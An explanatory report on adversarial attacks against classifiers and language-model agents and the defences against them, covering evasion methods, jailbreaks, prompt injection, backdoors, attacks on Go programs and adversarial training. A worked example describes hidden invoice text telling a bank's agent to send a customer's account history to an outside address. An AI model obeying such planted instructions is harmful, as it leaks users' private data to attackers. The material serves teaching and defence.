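# Adversarial attacks on predictive and generative AI, and the defences against them

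## What counts as an attack on a machine-learning model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make a machine-learning model fail, leak information or serve an attacker, and of the defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote, and the attacks exploit this reliance on data. Researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past learned spam filters, and in 2006 that false data could corrupt a system that learned to recognise computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published it as a common vocabulary for the field.

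Vassilev and colleagues divide models into predictive and generative. A predictive model outputs a label, score or number for an input, as a spam filter does. A generative model produces text, images, audio or code. Most industrial applications still used predictive models in early 2025, although chatbots get most of the attention.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a predictive model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Take one that sorts card payments into "legitimate" and "fraud". Its input, x, is a list of numbers describing the payment: the amount, the hour, the country, the time since the last purchase. The model also has parameters, or weights, θ. These are further numbers, a few dozen in a simple model and billions in a large neural network. Arithmetic on x and θ yields one score z(k) for each class k, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the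 scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all classes j.

A score of 2 for "legitimate" and 0 for "fraud" gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Training is the search for a good θ. The developer starts from random parameters and a pile of past payments whose true class, y, somebody has recorded. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on each of them, and the usual choice is L = −ln p(y). In the example the loss is 0.13 if the payment was in fact legitimate and 2.13 if it was fraud. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ states, for every parameter, how fast L would rise if that parameter went up slightly. So the training program moves each parameter a small step the other way,

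θ ← θ − η ∇L,

where η sets the size of the step, and it does this over and over until the loss stops falling. The developer then tests the model on payments held back from training and deploys it.

Training set the parameters to whatever values lowered the loss on the training data, and nobody chose or checked them one by one. Anyone who can alter that data therefore has some influence over the model. Someone who has θ can also use calculus to compute how the scores change with the input x, and so find which small changes to a payment would make it look more legitimate.

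### How a language model is built and used

A large language model is a classifier with a great many classes, one for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and software splits text into them before the model processes it. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

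Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining they minimise the same loss as above, with the true next token in the place of y. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token is already in the text, but pretraining needs a huge amount of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained on 11 trillion tokens. Developers therefore scrape much of the text from the web. A pretrained model will continue almost any text with more of the same, including abuse and instructions for crimes.

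Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. OpenAI first fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, on example answers written by people. Next, people compared pairs of outputs, and a second model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards outputs that the second model scored highly. Developers use the same methods for refusal training, which makes a model likely to decline certain requests. This training changes which answers are probable but does not reliably delete what the model learned in pretraining, and many attacks on generative models are attempts to extract what remains.

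The model works from its context, which is all the tokens it receives at one time. A company that builds an application normally puts a system prompt first, with instructions such as "You are a helpful financial assistant". The user's messages follow, along with the model's earlier replies and any documents the software has fetched. Many applications also give the model tools, such as web search or email. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. A language model running in such a loop is called an agent.

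A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

### Attacks, break-ins and accidents

Vassilev and colleagues confine the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. This excludes ordinary computer break-ins, such as a thief guessing an administrator's password and copying a customer database, even if the computer was running a model. It also excludes accidental failures, such as a fraud classifier blocking the card of a customer on holiday abroad because the training data held few foreign trips.

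Attacks on a model overlap with ordinary intrusion. Someone who steals a model's weights by breaking into a server has used conventional means, but can then study those weights to design inputs that fool the model. Tampering with the source code of a training library also counts in the taxonomy as a way to attack the model. The two seem to differ in the kind of flaw involved. An engineer can usually patch the faulty line of code that let an intruder in, but a neural network can mishandle a crafted input without containing a faulty line. The learning algorithms in wide use also lack the kind of security proof that some cryptography has under stated conditions, and Vassilev and colleagues concede that most defences were adopted because they have worked in practice so far.

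NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists cybersecurity attacks on AI systems separately from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".) The 2025 taxonomy counts some misuse as an attack, but only if the attacker gets around a technical restriction imposed by the system's owner. For example, a person who asks an unrestricted model for a fraudulent email and receives one has misused the model without attacking it, but disguising the same request to get past a model's refusal training is an attack.

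### Stage, goal, control and knowledge

Within each family of models, NIST classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

Attacks can take place during training or after deployment. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or the weights before the model is deployed. Once the model is deployed, the attacker usually has to work through its inputs and outputs. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training and must later present the trigger that activates it. Generative models have more points of entry during training, because one organisation may collect the data, another pretrain the model and a third fine-tune it.

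Three of the attacker's goals come from ordinary computer security. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system, for instance by poisoning a model until it is useless or by sending inputs that consume as much computing power as possible. An attack on integrity makes the output suit the attacker. An attack on privacy, which traditional security would call confidentiality, can target a company's secret weights or the records of people in the training data. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse. The categories describe aims more than methods, so one technique can fall under several of them. For example, text planted in a web page might stall an agent, distort its summary or make it forward private mail.

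In practice, attackers differ most in what they control. An attacker targeting a predictive model may control some of the training records, the labels on those records, the weights, the source code or the inputs at deployment, or may only be able to send queries. Labels are listed separately because an attacker can often add a record to the training set without controlling its label. An attacker targeting a generative model may also control outside resources, such as documents and web pages, that the model processes while it runs. Query access also varies by service. Some services return a probability for every class, while others return only the most likely label. Some language-model services let users adjust the randomness of the output or see the probabilities of individual tokens.

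In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while in a black-box attack they have access only to its outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between, as when the attacker knows the design of the network but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a company's private model, but researchers assume it because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should withstand the others. Knowledge of a model is separate from control over it. A former employee, for example, may remember everything about a fraud classifier but be unable to change anything except their own payments. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so everybody has white-box knowledge of it and can alter a copy at will.

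*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) instead sorts attacks by the direction of influence between data and models. Model extraction, which copies a model by querying it, runs from model to model, and the recovery of training data runs from model to data. Poisoning and jailbreaks share a category because both use data to make a model misbehave. The scheme shows well how one attack can help another; poisoning, for example, can make it easier to tell whose records a model was trained on. But unlike the NIST scheme, it groups attacks on the training set with attacks through the chat window, which a defender has to deal with in quite different places.

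That scheme is being revised. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks against agents and gives them their own index, with comments open until 18 December. Research has moved in the same direction. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract and sort the attacks described in 932 papers on the security of language models, leaving out attacks on training. Attempts to hijack tools and systems rose from 5% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 16% in the first half of 2026. Attempts to bypass safety training still made up 74%.

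### What "prompt injection" means

The names for attacks are inconsistent. Iyer and colleagues found one attack, an automated search for text that defeats refusal training, under 29 different names. Merging such variants reduced 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks, so a raw count of named attacks is a poor guide to how many there are.

"Prompt injection" is the most troublesome term because authors disagree about who the attacker is. Vassilev and colleagues use it for any attack that exploits the combination of untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted party. They call the attack direct if the system's user supplies the text, and indirect if a third party plants it in material the model will process. Iyer and colleagues use the term only for attacks that arrive through external data and treat jailbreaking as a separate category.

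The rest of this report follows the narrower usage, in which prompt injection means instructions that a third party plants in content that a model reads for someone else. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input by which the user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. We separate the two because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection.

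### A bank with two models

Suppose a bank runs a fraud classifier like the one above and retrains it every month on recent payments. Many of the labels come from customers' disputes. The bank also runs a customer-service agent built on a language model that it fine-tuned on old correspondence. The agent chats with customers, opens the documents and emails they send, looks up accounts and can issue small refunds.

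| Attack | Target | Stage | Goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Fraud classifier | Deployment | Integrity | Control over the details of a payment, and some way to learn how the classifier responds |
| Poisoning attack | Fraud classifier | Training | Integrity or availability | Payments that enter the training data; false disputes, to influence the labels |
| Backdoor | Language model behind the agent | Training and deployment | Integrity | Text on web pages that the model's developer collects, and a later chance to present the trigger |
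| Model extraction | Fraud classifier | Deployment | Privacy | Many queries, preferably answered with scores |
| Membership inference | Fraud classifier | Deployment | Privacy | A particular record, and the classifier's output for it |
| Training-data extraction | Agent | Deployment | Privacy | Access to the chat |
| Jailbreak | Agent | Deployment | Misuse | Access to the chat |
| Removal of safeguards by retraining | Language model behind the agent | Further fine-tuning after release | Misuse | Weights to download, or a service that fine-tunes the model on a customer's data |
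| Prompt injection | Agent | Deployment | Integrity, privacy or availability | An email or document that the agent will take into its context |

Some of these attacks are much harder for an outsider than they appear in the table. A card thief sees whether a payment went through but not its risk score, and may lose a stolen card with each failed attempt, so extracting the model this way would be slow and expensive. It would be much easier for an employee of a shop whose payment software displays the bank's risk scores.

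A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. The harm depends on what the data was. If a bank trained a model only on customers under investigation, an attacker who found that a customer's record was in the training data would learn that the customer was under investigation.

Unlike the other attacks, retraining a model to remove its safeguards need not touch the bank's systems. If the bank's agent runs on an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same model and retrain that copy to stop refusing requests, which leaves the bank's agent unchanged. The copy can still help in attacking the bank, because the attacker can test jailbreaks and prompt injections on it in private.

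If a customer talks the agent into a refund that the system prompt forbids, the attack is not clearly a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues would call it direct prompt injection, but it is closer to a jailbreak because the user is the attacker and the bank pays. In a different case, a fraudster emails a customer an invoice with a line of hidden text telling any AI system to send the account history to an outside address. The customer forwards the invoice to the agent and asks whether it looks genuine. If the agent obeys the hidden text, the fraudster has carried out a prompt injection through a customer who did nothing wrong.

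Attackers can also combine these methods. Vassilev and colleagues remark that model extraction is often a step towards another attack. For example, a thief with a good enough copy of the fraud classifier can test thousands of variations on a payment without getting a card blocked, then send the bank only the ones that the copy lets through.

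## How do crafted inputs make a deployed classifier fail?

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a deployed model. The simplest kind uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to make. A thief trying to get a payment past a fraud classifier could do this instead of altering payments at random, which might take thousands of tries. Most research on evasion uses images, because a change too small for a person to notice can still alter the model's output.

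### The attacker's problem

Take an image x whose true class is y, and let δ be the list of changes to its pixels. The attacker wants to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss from training. Training lowers it by changing θ, while the attacker holds θ fixed and raises it by changing the input. A targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class t, lowers L(θ, x + δ, t) instead. The perturbation bound ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. All three only roughly approximate what a person would notice. For example, moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every value in it, but a person would barely see the difference.

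Two groups published versions of this problem in 2013. In one of the papers, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to lower a malware detector's suspicion score while keeping each file within a set distance of the original. They noted that an attacker should push the score well below the threshold, because a defender can stop inputs that barely cross it by moving the threshold slightly.

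Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong class. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the results adversarial examples. Random noise so heavy that people could hardly read a set of handwritten digits still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

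A linear classifier shows why the direction of the change matters. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by the same amount, which is only about two and a half of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and together they add 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. If the attacker tossed a coin for each pixel's direction, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically move by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

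Reversing all the signs lowers the score by 1. If there are only two classes and the score is the correct class's lead over the other, a starting score of 0.5 means that the softmax probability of the correct class falls from 0.62 to 0.38. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form. With n pixels, weights of average size m and a limit of ε on the change to each pixel, the score moves by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

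### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel. For small changes, though, the gradient of the loss with respect to x does the same job, and Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method on it:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss and works backwards through the layers, as in training, but continues to the pixels to get a gradient for each one. The attacker then brightens or darkens each pixel by the same amount, ε, depending on the sign of its gradient. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a much larger network, classified a photograph.

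One step is exact only if the loss is linear in x. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, takes any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attack starts from a random point within the bound, and the attacker can repeat it from other starting points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 8 brightness levels, in steps of 2. They tested a network that they had trained to resist attack. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% after the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% after twenty steps of projected gradient descent.

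The loss has many separate peaks within the bound, so the attack could miss a much higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points with nearly equal losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, although a rare higher peak could still exist.

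Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the search for the smallest change that produces a target class t. In its L2 form, their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( max over k ≠ t of z(k) − z(t), −κ ).

The second term is positive as long as some other class scores higher than t. It stops falling once t leads by κ, so a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The attacker searches for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so Carlini and Wagner wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and optimised over w.

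The attack uses the scores z because the probabilities barely change when a network is confident. For one objective based on probabilities, the average gradient was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so a search balanced for one was badly balanced for the other. Using the scores mattered against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's softened probabilities. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks, so the earlier attacks had missed examples that existed.

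### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without the weights cannot compute the gradient, but can estimate it by experiment if the service returns scores. The attacker adds a faint random pattern u to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another and compares the probability p of the target class for the two. After n such pairs the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2σn) · Σ uᵢ [ p(x + σuᵢ) − p(x − σuᵢ) ],

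where σ sets the strength of the patterns. The attacker then takes a projected step with ĝ in place of the true gradient. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports a 99.2% success rate over 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen target classes and ε = 0.05, at a median of 11,550 queries per image. The same work includes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) puts the cost of one image in that attack at about 20,000 queries.

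An attacker does not need to estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes randomly placed square patches of an image as far as the bound allows and keeps the changes that help. For attacks that accept any wrong class, it needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the previous best L∞ method. It can also succeed against a model whose gradients are misleading, because it never uses them.

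If the service returns only a label, the attacker starts from an image that the model already puts in the wrong class and moves it towards the original without letting the label change back. *PopSkipJump* (2021) sets out the three steps of HopSkipJump, a widely used attack of this type:

1. Find the decision boundary, where the label flips, by repeatedly halving the line between the current image and the original.
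2. Ask for the labels of many random points close to the boundary. Adding up the directions that gave the wrong class and subtracting those that gave the right one yields an estimate of the perpendicular to the boundary.
3. Step along this perpendicular into the wrong class, then return to the first step.

Each round of HopSkipJump should end closer to the original input. The number of random points grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and the steps shrink. HopSkipJump needs only one label per random direction, whereas an earlier method called OPT ran a full search along each direction to measure the distance to the boundary. According to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), the number of queries determines how serious a threat such an attack is.

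Counting total queries treats them all as equal, but some have worse consequences for the attacker than others. A card thief, for example, loses a card only when the bank declines a payment. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) therefore separately counts the queries that a system would flag as malicious. An attack that uses few queries overall may still make many flagged ones while searching for the classifier's decision boundary.

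A transfer attack can avoid querying the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, computes adversarial examples for it and sends them to the target. Biggio and colleagues had already proposed this, and advised training the substitute on the target's own labels if the attacker could get them. Success rates vary widely. In one experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, examples made for one small network caused a 6.6% error rate in a slightly larger one, while examples made for a heavily constrained linear classifier caused 47%. The second set had more than twice the distortion of the first, but random noise with twice the distortion of the second set caused only 4.3%. Carlini and Wagner found that examples made with a high κ on an undefended network transferred well enough to break defensive distillation.

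A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a classifier fail on most images to which an attacker adds it. The attacker computes it once and reuses it on new images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) compares such patterns with random noise. To fool the classifier on a given image, random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor of about the square root of the number of pixels, which was 100 in the coin-toss example above. Universal patterns fool the classifier on most images at much smaller sizes than random noise, apparently because the classifier's decision boundaries near different images run in similar directions.

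### Glasses, road signs and malware

A pattern on a real object must keep working when the distance, angle and light change, and it must use colours a printer can reproduce. The attacker therefore confines the change to one region and looks for a pattern that lowers the average loss for the target class over many photographs or simulated views. The pattern often does not need to be invisible, because people pay little attention to odd glasses or a defaced sign.

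In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system misidentify the wearer as someone else. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. They tested only the classifier, and a complete driving system may also use maps or other sensors, so the figure does not measure how likely a car is to fail to stop.

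Malware must still run after an attacker alters it. A detector converts a file into a list of features, and following the gradient may produce a list that no working program could have. For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues treated removing content as infeasible, so their attack could only add it. They also included a term in the attack's objective that drew the altered file towards known harmless ones, because a model's scores are unreliable far from its training data. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of PDF attacks, reports that fewer than ten added keywords could get malware past a linear detector.

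Attackers can alter Windows programs in a similar way. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) describes a gradient attack that fooled MalConv, a neural network that classifies files from their raw bytes, by appending 2 to 10 kilobytes to the end of a program. The program never executes the extra bytes, so its behaviour stays the same. An attacker without access to gradients can use reinforcement learning to choose a sequence of edits, as in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). According to that paper, vendors set the alarm threshold high because most files are harmless and a lower threshold would cause constant false alarms. Malware therefore needs a smaller drop in its score to escape detection.

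### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go can be used to test whether adversarial attacks work only on vision systems. The attacker can't perturb the input and can only make legal moves. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program at the time, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits is roughly how many positions it examines before each move.

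In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. They could query KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version got KataGo to end the game early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers blocked this with a rule about passing, that version lost all 1,000 games it played.

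They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

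One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help. The adversary transferred poorly to two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, an adversary and the defended program took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced the network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each row below gives the result of a new adversary trained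 against the program named.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, after training on rings | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more such training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
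| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games once the program used 4,096 visits, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. But each defended program still lost many games to some new adversary, and training that adversary often took only a small fraction of the computation used to train the program. Given the transformer result, the network's original design is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share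 its weaknesses.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as small pockets in the space of inputs, too rare for random sampling to find. This is consistent with random noise having little effect, but it does not explain why two networks trained on different images would have pockets in the same places.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that classifiers can be fooled this way because networks behave too much like linear functions, a result of designers choosing nearly linear components to make training easier. Many tiny changes then add up, as in the 10,000-pixel example. The success of a one-step attack supports this explanation, as does Carlini and Wagner's finding that the target's score rose almost in a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves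 that, under certain conditions on their size, networks with random weights very probably have adversarial examples because they are nearly linear around a typical input. Because these networks are untrained, bad training data cannot be a necessary cause.

Other measurements are evidence against the linear account. A common type of network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the pieces along a line from an image. The fast gradient direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction did, and the adversarial example lay on a different piece from the original. The paper concludes that this falsifies the theory's basic assumption. The result certainly rules out a strict version of the theory, but a network's output can still change almost linearly along a line that crosses many pieces if their slopes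 are similar, which would reconcile the count with Carlini and Wagner's measurement. Near-linearity also only partly explains transfer, because it does not explain why separately trained networks should end up with similar slopes.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that images contain faint patterns that help to predict the class but that people do not use. They called these patterns non-robust features. To test the idea, they altered each training image slightly so that an existing network misclassified it, then relabelled the image with the wrong class the network had given. To a person, the new dataset looked mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance, so the slight changes must have carried real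 information about the new classes. If different networks learn the same faint patterns from similar data, an attack on one should often work on another.

The experiment does not identify the patterns or explain why people ignore them. Useful features also cannot explain why networks with random weights have adversarial examples, since those networks have not learned any features. Both explanations may therefore apply, with near-linearity in many dimensions making a network sensitive and the data determining which directions it is most sensitive to. Neither explains much about KataGo's rings, where the inputs are ordinary stones and an amateur can see the danger.

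### Inputs that waste computation

Some attacks on availability use inputs that make a model run slowly or use more energy. Vassilev and colleagues call these energy-latency attacks. The best-known are sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Sponge Examples* (2020). Some processors save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves fewer zeros inside the network takes more energy to process. With language models, the attacker can look for short strings that break into unusually many tokens or produce long outputs. In a simple search, the attacker measures the time or energy that each candidate input uses, keeps those that use the most, and varies them. This search raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200, depending on the model and task.

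Attackers can waste more computation on reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate working before they answer. *OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that slows these models by hiding an unrelated puzzle in a document they will read, which makes it also a form of prompt injection. The model works on the puzzle before answering the user's question. If the answer is still correct, the user may notice only the delay or a higher bill.

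Sudokus made better decoys than much harder problems. Across three reasoning models, a simple Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. *OverThink* hypothesises that a model can check each step of a Sudoku, so it keeps finding errors and going back, but cannot verify its progress on a problem that is too hard. These counts are for models from early 2025 and may differ for later ones. An operator can cap reasoning tokens, which limits how many a decoy can use up but also cuts short the reasoning on legitimate questions that need more.

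## Can a classifier be made robust to crafted inputs?

Adversarial training has held up best among the defences against evasion. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and trains it to give the correct label anyway. This helps considerably, but no classifier is fully robust even to small changes. The best publicly ranked model for the CIFAR-10 photographs still gets about a quarter of them wrong when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

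### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over θ. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum represents the attacker's best change to an image, and the outer minimum represents training the network against that change. For each batch, the training program runs projected gradient descent against the current network to find a harmful δ for each image, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their original labels.

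The program computes a new attack each time because a δ that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones. Danskin's theorem justifies the second step if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

If the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause is small enough, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. But projected gradient descent only approximates this maximum, so in practice the developer learns only that one attack failed.

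Adversarial training can fail if the attack used to generate the training examples is too weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks with ε = 12/255 had 80% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar failure and explained that one-step attacks produce such a narrow range of examples that a network can overfit to them.

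Developers therefore use several steps. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. The network must also be larger, because its decision boundary has to avoid a box of altered images around each original. Some small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way gave every image the same label.

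Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. One explanation is that the network learns to ignore the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, and so loses the useful information in them. Researchers still disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

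### How other defences failed

Many researchers looked for less demanding defences, such as leaving the classifier unchanged and adding a detector that flags suspicious inputs. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors. An attacker who knows the detector can include its score in the attack's objective and search for an input that both fools the classifier and passes as normal. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) addresses the same problem with a modified form of projected gradient descent.

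Other defences appeared to work because they left the attacker without a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives projected gradient descent no direction in which to change the image. Adversarial examples still exist, but this attack cannot find them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

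Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around it. Call the rounding step g and the classifier f. The attacker runs the image through both as usual, but on the way back pretends that g did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

This works because g(x) is close to x, so a direction that raises the loss for one usually raises it for the other. The substitute can be any smooth function that resembles the step it replaces. Athalye and colleagues named the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They found that the attacker should use the substitute only on the backward pass, because using it on the forward pass too worked much less well or not at all.

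Two other kinds of masking require different attacks. If a defence alters each image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence runs a long loop of computation, the gradient can vanish or explode, so the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks cut accuracy to 0% for four of these, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the seventh. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, and the new attacks did not lower its accuracy below the published figure.

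Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers of ballot marks whose probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly those values, which made the gradients vanish. Warning signs include one-step attacks beating many-step ones and black-box attacks beating white-box ones. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means that the attack is faulty.

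A defence needs to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break that particular defence. Designers began to run such attacks on their own defences, but often did so poorly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

### AutoAttack and the current records

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make weak testing less common. It runs four attacks on each image, and the image counts as correctly classified only if all of them fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between scores, so that making all of a network's scores larger does not hide the gradient. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradient.

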